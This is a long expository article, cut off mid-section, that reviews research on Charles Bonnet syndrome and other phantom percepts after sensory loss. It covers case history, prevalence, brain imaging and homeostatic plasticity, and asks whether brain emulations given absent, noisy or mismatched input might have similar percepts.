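# Phantom percepts from missing or faulty sensory input, in people and in brain emulations

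## What are phantom percepts, and why do they matter for brain emulation?

A phantom percept is a sight, sound or other sensation that has no matching external stimulus and arises from lost or altered sensory input. Some people with failing eyes see figures or patterns, some with damaged hearing hear ringing or hissing, and many amputees feel their missing limb. The naturalist and philosopher Charles Bonnet published the first case report of the visual form in 1760, about his grandfather Charles Lullin, a retired magistrate in Geneva.

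Lullin was close to ninety when he dictated his own account to a secretary in the spring of 1759. *Towards dusk the images appear* (2014), a chapter on the case, retells it. He had a cataract operation on his left eye in October 1753 and could see through a convex lens until September 1756, when that eye went completely blind. His right eye, which was also operated on, kept some sight, but not enough for reading or writing. In February 1758 he saw something like a blue handkerchief with a small yellow circle in each corner. It followed his gaze and hid whatever lay behind it, though he could make it vanish by moving his eyes to the right. One August day, while two granddaughters were visiting, two young men in splendid red and grey cloaks appeared on his left. Lullin asked the women why they had not told him they were bringing such handsome gentlemen. They had seen no one, and within moments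 the men dissolved.

Bonnet's *Œuvres d'histoire naturelle et de philosophie*, the collected edition that reprints his 1760 text, lists many more visions. The old man saw people, birds, carriages, buildings that rose before his eyes, and tapestries that changed into richer ones or gave way to bare walls. The visions were silent, and as sharp and vivid as real objects. Bonnet did not name the man in the main text, but a later footnote identifies him as Lullin. It adds that Lullin would interrupt a story from history to report that his tapestry was filling with pictures in gilt frames, joke about it, and calmly resume the story.

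Bonnet explained the visions by proposing that sensations depend on the movement of fibres in the brain, and that the sensation is the same whether an outside object or something inside the body moves them. He thought the fibres that serve reflection were undisturbed in Lullin, so the old man could judge that his visions were not real. Bonnet's anatomy is obsolete, but the idea that a brain can produce a sight without the eye, and that judging the sight is separate from having it, has lasted. The neurologist Georges de Morsier later named the condition Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS). People with CBS have visual hallucinations after sight loss, without dementia or psychosis, and usually know that the images are not real.

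### Hallucinations, illusions and mental images

A hallucination is a perception-like experience without a matching outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Altieri and Battaglini (2026), in *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a review of the mechanisms of Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS), follow the American Psychiatric Association in separating hallucinations from illusions, in which a person misperceives a stimulus that is present. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in opposite directions. The lines still look unequal after a person measures them. *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy* notes that people may know an illusion is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

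Mental imagery also lacks an outside stimulus, but people create it themselves and generally know that they did. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* describes experiments in which the researcher Kunzendorf had people look at a picture on one side of a fixation point while imagining the same picture on the other side, then asked them which one they had imagined. The question makes sense only because imagery can closely resemble perception. Bonnet distinguished visions from mental imagery on the grounds that people do not choose their visions and cannot drive them away by thinking about something else.

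Phantom percepts are hallucinations caused by lost or altered sensory input. The most common example is probably tinnitus, in which a person hears a sound, often ringing or hissing, that has no outside source. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* classes phantom perception as technically a form of hallucination, but in practice uses the term only for simple percepts, such as the ringing of tinnitus, and contrasts these with the complex hallucinations of psychiatric and organic brain disorders. Complexity is an awkward basis for this distinction, though, because Lullin's hallucinations of gentlemen in silver-trimmed hats were complex but had the same kind of cause as tinnitus. Carpenter, Jolly and Bridge make the same connection in *The Elephant in the Room*, an earlier review of Charles Bonnet syndrome, where they suggest that the syndrome may be "phantom vision",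 a counterpart of phantom limbs and of the musical hallucinations that some people with hearing loss have.

Insight means knowing that a hallucination is not real. People can gain it late, as Lullin did when he at first took the two men for guests. Carpenter and colleagues note that this happens when an image suits its surroundings. For example, a visitor in the drawing room takes longer to recognize as a hallucination than an elephant in the street.

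### From eye and ear to cortex

Neurons, the signalling cells of the nervous system, communicate mainly by firing brief electrical pulses. In the eye, receptor cells at the back of the retina respond to light, and the retina's output cells send pulses along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. From there the signals go to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head and on to higher visual areas, some of which respond especially to faces, objects or colours. In the ear, hair cells in the cochlea turn vibration into signals that the auditory nerve carries to the brainstem. The signals then pass through several relays to the auditory cortex at the side of the brain. Feedback connections also carry signals in the other direction, which lets higher areas alter the processing in lower ones.

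Deafferentation is the partial or complete loss of the nerve signals that normally reach a brain area. Neurons in the area keep firing after this loss because outside signals were never the only thing that made them fire. Neurons also leak electrical charge, release small amounts of chemical transmitter at random, and receive most of their connections from other neurons inside the brain. Firing that is not caused by an outside stimulus is called spontaneous activity, and it happens all the time in healthy brains.

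Losing input can increase this activity. Through slow changes called homeostatic plasticity, neurons become more or less excitable to keep their average firing near a set level. Altieri and Battaglini compare one form of it to a thermostat. When a neuron's input drops, its connections strengthen until its firing rate recovers. The stronger connections amplify whatever signals remain, including those from within the brain. Their review also lists changes in the cells that inhibit their neighbours and in the range of stimuli a neuron responds to.

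A higher firing rate alone does not explain why someone sees a gentleman in a cloak. Many theories therefore add a generative model, a learned model that can produce likely sensory patterns as well as recognise them. Someone who has seen thousands of faces can make out a face in poor light, and can also dream one. On this view, the visual cortex constantly predicts the scene and checks its predictions against signals from the eye. When those signals fail, the predictions go unchecked. The psychologist Ronald Melzack reached a similar position from studying phantom limbs. He argued that the brain generates the experience of the body and that sensory inputs "merely modulate that experience; they do not directly cause it".

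Researchers disagree about how much deafferentation explains. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* describes it as the most widely accepted account of CBS, in which reduced input leads to compensatory overactivity, which produces images. Altieri and Battaglini consider it necessary but not sufficient. Most people who lose sight never have such visions, and those who do have them only occasionally, even though the eye damage is constant. For any artificial brain, this means that faulty input would create a risk of phantom percepts without making them certain.

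### What an emulation is, and what it needs for senses

A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation meant to reproduce how a particular brain works, based on a detailed scan of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe software so faithful to the original brain that it would behave in essentially the same way. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, set much of the field's vocabulary. No human emulation exists, and the closest attempts are of worms, young fish and flies.

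"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation" in this literature. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce its internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation that isn't an emulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

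Much of the argument from human patients to emulations depends on this difference. A program trained on Lullin's letters might describe a blue handkerchief while containing nothing that resembles a deprived visual cortex. A good emulation of Lullin would reproduce that cortex, including its spontaneous activity. Whether its neurons would also grow more excitable after losing input depends on whether the builders had copied the slow plasticity as well as the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on this point, from networks whose connections never change to networks in which connections grow and disappear. An inference from CBS to an emulation therefore holds only if the model includes the processes that produce the percepts in people, in enough detail that they still work.

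The emulated brain would have no eyes or ears. A camera produces brightness values and a microphone produces pressure readings, not nerve pulses. The sensory interface converts this data, or data from a virtual world, into nerve signals that the simulated brain can use. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, a simulated environment acts on a simulated body, and the body model sends sensory signals to the brain model. Alternatively, the brain model controls a robot or biological body through translation software. Engineers could also feed signals directly into the simulated brain, but these would have to "make sense as neural signals".

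A good sensory interface for a brain emulation copies the limits of the sense organs as well as their abilities. *Definition of Tinnitus* gives the example of an object vibrating 25,000 times a second, which a dog hears and a human does not, because the human cochlea does not respond at that frequency. A microphone might pick up the vibration, and an interface that passed it on would send the auditory cortex something no human ear had ever sent it.

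Builders could perhaps leave the senses out of an emulation that runs only briefly. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an entry-level emulation need not have all the original senses or a natural body, and that simulated bodies and worlds are necessary only so far as they keep the brain functioning in the short term. For long runs they consider embodiment and communication important, and they cite work from 1966 in which sensory or motor deprivation seemed to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They also distinguish an "adequate" environment, which supplies enough input to activate and test the emulation, from a "convincing" one, which the emulation could hardly tell from reality. They suggest that a convincing environment might be needed only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals is at stake. The cheapest early emulations would therefore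 also have the poorest sensory input.

### Absent, noisy and mismatched input

Absent input means that no signals arrive at all, which is a more severe condition than darkness or silence. The output cells of a healthy retina keep firing in the dark, as do the fibres of the auditory nerve in a quiet room, so the brain still receives signals in both cases. An emulation whose interface sent only zeros would be closer to someone with a severed optic nerve. Altieri and Battaglini recount a case of someone in roughly that position, from a paper called "Phantom Vision". A man lost his left eye in an explosion, had surgery to remove the whole eyeball, and afterwards saw malformed clouds coming from the empty socket.

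When input is noisy, the simulated optic nerve fires, but its signals carry no information about any scene, like static on an untuned television. A faulty camera or a retina model with badly estimated settings could cause this. In diseased human eyes, input is often both noisy and partly missing, because a failing retina sends fewer and less reliable signals.

Mismatched input has structure, but the signals are wrongly coded, wrongly timed or in conflict with one another. Signals could be wrongly coded if a generic retina model were attached to the scan of a particular brain, which had spent decades adjusting to its own retina. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulated brain might adapt to a standard spinal cord, but that this could take months of subjective time, and they raise a similar concern about the retina. Signals would conflict if the simulated eyes signalled movement while the simulated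 inner ear signalled rest.

Timing faults can come from run speed, which is how fast simulated time passes in an emulation compared with ordinary time. If an emulation runs at a tenth of normal speed and receives live sound, one second of speech arrives within a tenth of a simulated second, and a voice at 200 vibrations per second reaches the simulated ear at 2,000 per simulated second. Voices would sound squeaky, and people seen through a live camera would seem to move too fast. Slowing a virtual environment to match the brain removes the problem, but this fix isn't available for live input from the real world.

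The boundary between mismatch and noise is not sharp. If the coding is scrambled badly enough, the simulated cortex may be unable to extract anything from it, even though an engineer who knew how it was scrambled could recover the picture.

### Activity, experience and distress

Whether such an emulation would have phantom percepts is really several questions, and evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

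In an emulation, the easiest question to settle would be whether abnormal activity occurs. The operators could record every simulated neuron and compare its firing with and without proper input, which requires no theory of consciousness.

Even in people, unusual brain activity is not always experienced. Carpenter and colleagues report that brain scans of people with CBS found overactive visual areas between hallucinations as well as during them. *Musical Hallucinations in Chronic Pain* describes a patient whose musical hallucinations had faded when her phantom limb pain became severe, and returned when doctors electrically stimulated a region at the front of her brain. One explanation the paper offers is that the music had persisted in a latent, barely perceptible form. With an emulation, there is a larger doubt about whether it experiences anything at all. Sandberg and Bostrom use the separate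 term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report.

Phantom percepts distress some people but not others. Lullin's visions amused him, but other people with CBS are frightened, often more because they fear for their sanity than because of the images themselves. Lullin could check what he saw by remembering how his rooms normally looked, moving his eyes, or asking his granddaughters. Elsewhere in the same work, Bonnet imagines a statue that lacks such checks because it has so far used only its sense of smell. He writes that if some inner cause moved its fibres as strongly as a real rose would, the statue would have a kind of vision and mistake it for reality. If an emulation experiences anything, one with a single poor source of sensory input and nobody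 to ask might be more like the statue than like Lullin.

That proviso also matters morally. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for, and that a suffering human emulation would be as bad as a suffering human. Such suffering might be hard to notice. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains an emulation called Emma and tries to keep her out of brain states known to accompany human pain. For much of her training, Emma would be in states well outside the normal human range, where neuroscience might offer little guidance. The company would also have more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

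## What do people see after losing their sight, and what happens in the visual cortex?

Researchers usually divide the hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) into simple ones, such as flashes of light, blobs of colour and plain shapes, and complex ones, such as faces, people, animals and landscapes. Altieri and Battaglini count geometric patterns as complex, whereas *The Relationship Between Physical Activity, Sleep, and Hallucinations* counts them as simple. Many patients have both kinds, and simple images sometimes develop into complex ones.

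Bridge, Wyllie and colleagues (2024), in *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain*, asked six people with CBS what they saw. One described a horse with people standing around it, and another a room in a childhood home that was long gone. The images also included cartoon faces, Victorian wallpaper, a miniature Ferris wheel and barbed wire. A man with an inherited retinal disease saw a cattle farm with one eye and an iceberg with the other. Another man watched wildebeest run silently across his blinds at night, as in a black-and-white film. None of the six heard sounds with the images, and none believed the images were real.

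Some features recur from patient to patient. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss* (Forte, Assaf and colleagues, 2025) describes typical figures as silent, indifferent to the observer, sometimes tiny, and often dressed in elaborate hats, uniforms or cloaks. Lullin's two visitors would fit this description well. According to Altieri and Battaglini, 72% of the hallucinations are in colour, about 63% move, and 85% appear in the centre of the visual field. The hallucinations look sharp even to people whose remaining sight is blurred, which suggests that the higher visual areas can still produce detail that the eye no longer supplies.

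The images usually stay within the damaged part of the visual field. People who lose half of the field after a stroke, a condition called hemianopia, may find that their hallucinations vanish as soon as they move their eyes to look at them. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2026), a review of the brain research, interprets this as evidence that good input from the healthy half of the field can settle activity in the visual cortex.

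Tiredness, drowsiness, stress, isolation, and dim or very bright light can bring on an episode. Patients may be able to end one by turning on a lamp, blinking, looking straight at the image, speaking to it or walking towards it. Most episodes last seconds or minutes, but one cataract patient saw a pattern of rhomboids and rosettes spread over walls, floors and people for several hours at a time, and sometimes all day.

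### When the hallucinations start and how long they persist

Hallucinations often take more than a year to appear when sight fails gradually, but only hours or days when it fails suddenly, according to *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*. daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* that their 19 participants began hallucinating anywhere from immediately to 19 years after losing sight. The researchers suggest that either the loss of input must pass some critical level before hallucinations start, or the delay varies a great deal.

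Slow adaptation alone doesn't easily explain the fast cases. In one report, a man of 68 began to hallucinate three hours after surgeons stitched his eyelid shut, and stopped two hours after they removed the stitch. Homeostatic plasticity is probably too slow to come and go within a few hours. The older release theory fits this timing better. It holds that signals from the eye normally suppress spontaneous activity in the cortex, so the activity could break through as soon as the signals stop. Both processes may occur, with release explaining the early cases and plasticity the late ones.

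Once hallucinations start, they may occur in a single phase lasting days or months, alternate with periods of remission, or be continuous. Forte and colleagues write that CBS tends to go away on its own, but they also report that about three-quarters of patients still hallucinate five years after diagnosis, though less often and for shorter periods.

### How common is CBS?

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Subhi and colleagues (2022), which pooled studies of people aged 40 or over with low vision and found that 19.7% had CBS. Applying that rate to worldwide figures for visual impairment, they estimated that 47.2 million people have it. Altieri and Battaglini, and Jones and Moosajee's editorial *Charles Bonnet syndrome* (2025), show that newer figures differ widely. The lowest recent figure comes from *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*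 (Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues, 2026), which reports CBS diagnoses in 11 of 391 people at a Danish hospital.

| Group studied | Share with CBS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People with low vision, pooled | 19.7% (95% interval 13.8–26.4%) | Altieri and Battaglini |
| Eye patients of all kinds, pooled | 10.2% (7.2–14.1%) | Altieri and Battaglini |
| Vision rehabilitation patients, pooled | 24.6% | Altieri and Battaglini |
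| Glaucoma patients at university clinics | 2.8% (0.7–6.1%) | Altieri and Battaglini |
| Glaucoma patients at rehabilitation centres | 20.1% (16.8–23.6%) | Altieri and Battaglini |
| Patients with geographic atrophy, an advanced macular disease | 20.8% | Jones and Moosajee |
| Patients referred for cataract surgery on both eyes | 2.8% | Nielsen and colleagues |

Much of this spread reflects how badly the people in each study saw. The two glaucoma figures concern the same disease, but people attend rehabilitation centres because their sight is already a serious problem. The cataract patients mostly saw fairly well. Complex hallucinations affected 4.9% of them overall, but 10.0% of those whose better eye needed letters at least three times the normal size. Poor sight in the better eye was also a statistical predictor of CBS. However, with only 11 cases, just three of them in people with sight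 that poor, Nielsen and colleagues could not say how steeply the risk rises.

Prevalence estimates also depend on what counts as a hallucination. When an interviewer asked the 391 cataract patients whether they had ever seen things that were not there, 45 said yes. Further questions showed that 26 of them had had only simple hallucinations, floaters in the eye, or illusions such as mistaking a coat rack for a person. Another eight had complex hallucinations only while falling asleep or waking up. That left the 11 diagnosed cases. Counting all 45 would have given a prevalence of 11.5%.

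Patients may also not report their hallucinations. Nine of the 19 people with complex hallucinations in the Danish study had never told anyone about them, and only 6% of all participants had previously heard that poor sight can cause hallucinations. The figure of 47.2 million depends on whether a rate from studies with varying definitions holds for visually impaired people everywhere. A safer estimate is that CBS affects perhaps one or two in ten people with seriously impaired sight, and far fewer of those with mild impairment.

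A cataract clouds the lens and leaves the retina intact, so the nerve cells are still there but receive a dim, scattered image. Eight of the 11 cataract patients had no other eye disease. Case reports describe hallucinations that stopped after surgeons replaced the clouded lens. CBS therefore seems able to occur while the eye is still connected to the brain, if the image reaching the eye's receptors is bad enough.

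### Loss of one eye, and blindness from birth

Many descriptions of CBS require severe loss of sight, sometimes defined as more than 60%. Forte and colleagues challenge this with the case of a 67-year-old woman who had normal sight in her left eye. Surgeons removed her right eye, which had been affected by a melanoma, in March 2022, and the hallucinations began the next day. Two years later she still had them several times a week, and saw things such as kingfishers, a decorated Christmas tree, and a robot that sat between her and her husband in the car.

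The team found nine similar cases in the literature. Eight of those patients began to hallucinate within two days of losing sight in one eye, and the ninth after three months. In five cases the eye was only covered, by a patch, a stitched lid or a surgical reconstruction. Four of them stopped hallucinating within two days of having the eye uncovered, and the fifth stopped after four days with the eye still covered. Case reports like these show that CBS can follow sight loss in one eye, but not how often it does. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* describes this form as rare and usually brief, presumably because the good eye still sends input to the visual cortex.

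The same review mentions a patient who suddenly became nearly blind in one eye and whose hallucinations stopped when a patch covered that eye. In the surgical cases, patches seemed to cause hallucinations. The difference may be that those patches blocked useful signals, whereas this one blocked faulty signals that conflicted with those from the healthy eye. If so, hallucinations depend on the quality of the signals reaching the brain as well as the quantity.

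People blind from birth generally do not develop CBS. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* cites a 2003 review by Menon and colleagues for this, and suggests that their visual cortex may have reorganised to serve other senses. The evidence is thin, and someone who has never seen might not recognise an experience as visual. Still, the claim fits the idea that CBS draws on patterns the cortex learned while it received images. If a scan of a sighted adult captured the learned connections, the emulation would contain such patterns even if it never had a camera.

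### Scanning people while they hallucinate

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons after a few seconds. In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues used it to scan people with CBS and found that activity in the lower part of the visual cortex rose before and during hallucinations. The active areas matched the content of the hallucinations. When people hallucinated colours, an area that normally handles colour was active, and when they hallucinated faces, one that responds to faces was active. *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia* describes a similar match between hallucinated patterns and a region specialised for geometrical forms.

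These results support part of Bonnet's theory, that the same specialised units of the brain serve normal perception and hallucinations (ffytche, 2013, *The Hallucinating Brain*). Martinelli and colleagues (2020) found another kind of evidence in people who had lost half of their visual field after a stroke. These people hallucinated only if the damage had reached the primary visual cortex and spared the later visual areas, which apparently have to survive to make the images.

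The match between active visual areas and the content of hallucinations doesn't explain what triggers the activity. To investigate this, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) studied the timing of the activity in *How do the blind ‘see’?*. They recruited five people with CBS who were blind or nearly blind, 11 people who had gone blind later in life and did not hallucinate, and 13 sighted people. Three of the five people with CBS could report their hallucinations as they happened. One woman saw a continuous stream of still images, another saw the face of an unfamiliar man, and a man saw distorted faces and rotating objects. The other two saw flashes or kaleidoscopic patterns that changed too fast to report.

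The three lay in the scanner with their eyes closed and spoke or pressed a button when a hallucination appeared. The researchers then made films that imitated the hallucinations and showed them to the sighted group. As a further comparison, all participants imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns when asked.

Areas throughout the visual cortex were active during hallucinations. The pattern partly resembled the activity that the films produced in sighted people and the activity that deliberate imagery produced in blind people who had no hallucinations. The location of brain activity alone therefore does not distinguish a hallucination from deliberate imagery.

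Hallucinations differed from watching films and from imagery in the timing of brain activity. Hahamy and colleagues slid a standard response curve along each person's data, one brain image at a time, and noted where it fitted best. In the early and middle visual areas, the hallucinating participants' signal began to rise on average 2.33 brain images before they reported anything. In the sighted group watching the films, the lead was only 0.26 images, and imagery produced no such early rise. The hallucinating group's lead was longest in the early visual areas and shrank towards the higher ones. The team concludes that spontaneous activity slowly builds up in the early visual cortex until it crosses a threshold and triggers activity in the rest of the visual system.

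One objection is that the participants reported their hallucinations late. The team replies that the three said they could report them as promptly as they had once reported real sights. It also argues, fairly convincingly, that late reports would have shifted the timing of activity in every visual area by the same amount.

A bigger weakness is that the result comes from three people, one of whom had no gaps between her hallucinations. In her case, the build-up preceded a change of image rather than the start of a hallucination. Her images changed about 124 times in each eight-minute scan, or roughly once every four seconds. The fMRI signal rises and falls more slowly than that, so the responses to successive images must have overlapped.

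### Is the visual cortex too excitable?

In most studies, researchers have scanned people between hallucinations, because nobody can predict when one will come. They look for lasting differences between the visual cortex of people with CBS and that of people with similar eye disease who don't hallucinate. The usual hypothesis is that the visual cortex of people with CBS is hyperexcitable, meaning that its neurons fire too readily.

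Painter and colleagues tested this in 2018 with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical rhythms through the scalp. They showed people a light that flickered at a fixed rate and measured how strongly the brain's signals followed it. Flicker at the edge of vision produced a stronger response in people with macular degeneration who hallucinated than in patients who didn't or in people with healthy eyes. The extra response seemed to come mainly from V2, the area next to the primary visual cortex.

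daSilva Morgan and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They matched their 19 people with CBS to 18 people who had eye disease but had never hallucinated. The two groups had the same average age, 79, and similar sight with both eyes open. Most people in both groups had macular degeneration. Nine of the CBS group had mainly simple hallucinations and ten had mainly complex ones.

The most direct test of excitability used transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and makes the neurons below it fire. Over the visual cortex, a strong enough pulse produces a phosphene, a brief flash that only the person can see. The weakest pulse that produces one is the phosphene threshold, and a lower threshold indicates a more excitable cortex. The team mixed in fake pulses to catch false reports and excluded one control participant who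 also saw flashes with the fake pulses.

That left 14 people with CBS and 15 controls. The median threshold was 73% of the machine's maximum output in the CBS group and 78% in the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.162). But thresholds varied much more within the CBS group, and people with lower thresholds had more severe hallucinations. After the team allowed for age, the correlation between threshold and severity was −0.62 (p = 0.024), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

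This result does not show that people with CBS have a more excitable visual cortex than other people who have lost sight, but a study of 29 people could miss a moderate difference. The visual cortex might have become more excitable in both groups after they lost sight, as it does in sighted people after a short time in the dark, but the study had no sighted group for comparison.

Within the CBS group, the correlation tentatively suggests that excitability affects how severe the hallucinations are once someone has them. Excitability was related to severity and to how irritating people found the hallucinations, but not to how often they came, how long they lasted or how much they distressed people. If excitability triggered the hallucinations, one would expect it to affect their frequency. Causation could also run the other way, since years of hallucinating might change the cortex.

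Altieri and Battaglini interpret the wide spread of thresholds as a sign of unstable excitability, and say that more severe hallucinations went with greater instability. The data don't support this reading, because the spread was between different people and hallucination severity correlated with the threshold itself. Showing instability would require measuring the same person's threshold repeatedly, which daSilva Morgan and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

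The same participants also had fMRI scans while they alternated between sweeping their gaze across a checkerboard and looking at a grey screen. A whole-brain comparison found no difference between the groups. In regions the team had chosen beforehand, the CBS group responded less to the checkerboard, most clearly in the visual areas just beyond the first two (p = 0.006). The difference in the first two areas was weaker. Its reported p-value of 0.036 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

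daSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that an overexcited cortex responds more weakly to the checkerboard because it is already very active at rest, so the checkerboard can add little. But fMRI of this kind measures only the difference between two conditions, and a cortex that was quiet at rest and responded weakly would give the same result.

The EEG recordings offer some support for the idea of a busy cortex. The alpha rhythm, a wave of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, normally weakens when people open their eyes. It fell by a median of 34% in the controls but only 11% in the CBS group. In the CBS group, people with lower phosphene thresholds also tended to have smaller responses to the checkerboard, but the controls showed no such relationship.

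Most of these differences came from the ten people with mainly complex hallucinations. The nine with mainly simple ones looked much like the controls, but the groups were too small to show whether the two kinds have different causes. Differences in remaining eyesight could also explain some of the results. The team matched the groups on sight with both eyes open, which mostly reflects the better eye, and did not measure how much peripheral vision each person had left. If the controls had more, that alone would have made them respond more strongly to the checkerboard.

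The flicker and checkerboard results are hard to reconcile because the visual cortex of people with CBS responded too much in one study and too little in the other. Researchers have explained both results as hyperexcitability. Both explanations could be correct, since the studies used different stimuli and methods, but a hypothesis that can explain opposite results needs a more direct test. A 2022 trial tried to reduce excitability by applying a weak inhibitory current to the back of the head in most of the same CBS participants, and they hallucinated less often. This is better evidence than any of the correlations that hyperexcitability helps cause the hallucinations.

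### Looking for a chemical or structural cause

If the cortex is too excitable, its chemistry might explain why. GABA is the main chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another, and glutamate is the main one they use to excite one another. Bridge and colleagues measured both in their six people with CBS and in six people of similar age, sex and eyesight who did not hallucinate. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of a chemical in a block of brain tissue a few centimetres across. One block was in the early visual cortex and the other was in the lateral occipital cortex, which helps to recognise objects.

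They found no significant difference in either chemical in either area. In the early visual cortex, GABA levels were nearly identical, at 3.64 and 3.55 units. In the object area, they were 3.44 in the CBS group and 3.90 in the controls. This gap of about 12% was in the direction they had predicted, but with so few people it could be chance (p = 0.13). They calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

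Jones and Moosajee correctly summarise the study as providing no support for either a chemical imbalance or deafferentation, but the result is not evidence against them. This is partly because each measurement averaged activity over more than eight minutes, so a brief drop in GABA just before a hallucination would probably not have shown up.

Studies of brain structure have revealed equally little. In 2022, Firbank and colleagues found no difference in the shape or wiring of the visual cortex between people with CBS and people with similar eye disease but no CBS. An earlier study of one patient reported thinner cortex in several regions, but Bridge and colleagues note that the comparison groups were on average 40 years younger. Outside the visual cortex, Lawn and ffytche found less grey matter in parts of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. People with Parkinson's disease who hallucinate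 show a similar reduction, so it may have more to do with hallucinations in general than with sight loss.

Most of these studies did not capture hallucinations as they happened. Piarulli and colleagues recorded one patient's EEG during hallucinations and found that alpha activity rose at the back of the head. daSilva Morgan's group had found low alpha activity between hallucinations, at least in people with complex ones. One patient is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that brain activity in people prone to hallucinations may change considerably once a hallucination begins.

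### Is losing input enough?

Altieri and Battaglini think that deafferentation makes hallucinations possible but is not enough to cause them, for three reasons: most people who lose their sight don't hallucinate, the images are too organised to come from random firing, and the hallucinations come and go.

The first reason is hard to dismiss because even in the low-vision studies, about four in five people did not have CBS. Those people may have lost less input, in ways that measures such as reading letters on a chart are too crude to reveal, and this may explain some of the variation. But it can't easily explain why people with cataracts and moderately good sight hallucinated while the 11 blind controls in the study by Hahamy and colleagues did not. If the amount of lost input were all that mattered, the blind group should have been at much greater risk.

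The other two reasons are weaker. Random firing could produce an organised image if it activated a network that had learned to represent faces and houses. Hahamy's group proposes roughly this, and other researchers had already explored the idea with a computer model in 2013. Hallucinations could also come and go without an intermittent cause, because spontaneous activity that fluctuates at random would cross a fixed threshold only now and then. But these explanations still require more than lost input. They depend on a trained network and a threshold that only some people's brains reach.

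Doctors diagnose Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) only in people who have lost sight, so CBS requires some loss of visual input (deafferentation) by definition. Visual hallucinations in general don't require it, because people with dementia or psychosis can have them with healthy eyes.

The additional factor is still unknown. daSilva Morgan's group suggests that people who never hallucinate may have been protected by a cortex that was already less excitable before their sight failed. Another candidate is acetylcholine, a chemical that helps set how much weight the brain gives to incoming signals. Its level falls when people are drowsy, which is also when many patients hallucinate, and drugs that block it can cause hallucinations.

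Altieri and Battaglini favour the explanation that early and higher visual areas lose their coordinated timing, which would leave the brain's expectations uncorrected by input from the eyes. They concede that few studies have tested this in people with CBS. Part of their evidence is the EEG work of daSilva Morgan and colleagues, who placed seven of their eight electrodes over the back of the head and analysed the strength of the rhythms there. Those recordings can't show whether distant areas had lost their coordinated timing.

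Nearly all of these studies compared different people at a single point in time, so they can't show whether people who hallucinate were already different before they lost their sight. If they were, a faithful emulation would inherit the scanned person's susceptibility, and emulations of two people could react differently to the same faulty camera.

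## How can a network without input produce images?

Brain scans can show that the visual cortex is active during a hallucination, but not how losing signals from the eye leads someone to see a face. To study that step, researchers have tracked what neurons in animals do when their input stops, and have used computer models to test what the same changes would do in a network that has learned to represent objects.

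### How deprived neurons regain their activity

In some of the clearest measurements, researchers kept one eye of each rat shut and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex for days while the animals moved freely. Firing dropped over the first two days, then returned to its usual rate over the next two or three, although the eye was still closed. Later recordings showed that each neuron returned to its own earlier rate, and that it did so while the rats were awake and active, not while they slept. Teichert, Liebmann and colleagues (2017) found in *Homeostatic plasticity and synaptic scaling in the adult mouse auditory cortex* that the auditory cortex of adult mice recovers within about three days of hearing loss.

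A neuron can regain its firing rate in several ways. In synaptic scaling, it strengthens all its excitatory connections by the same factor. Turrigiano, Leslie, Desai and colleagues (1998) first described this in *Activity-dependent scaling of quantal amplitude in neocortical neurons*, after silencing neurons with a toxin for many hours. A neuron can also change its intrinsic excitability, usually by altering the ion channels in its membrane so that it needs less input to fire. Or it can lose some of the connections that inhibit it.

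These changes would each affect a blind person's cortex differently. Scaling only multiplies the signals that arrive, so it can't revive a completely silent connection. Higher intrinsic excitability and weaker inhibition bring a neuron closer to firing even if it receives nothing from the eye.

In *Synaptic scaling and homeostatic plasticity in the mouse visual cortex in vivo* (2013), Keck, Keller and colleagues looked for scaling in living mice. Six hours after they destroyed both retinas, activity in the visual cortex had fallen to about 60% of its earlier level. It later recovered, and connections did strengthen. *Induction of excitatory brain state governs plastic functional changes* attributes the recovery to scaling, but according to *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, Keck's team noted that scaling could not fully explain it. In the group's related experiments, the number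 of inhibitory connections dropped sharply within one or two days of retinal damage. Over the following weeks, new excitatory connections formed, and the neurons that had lost their input began to respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

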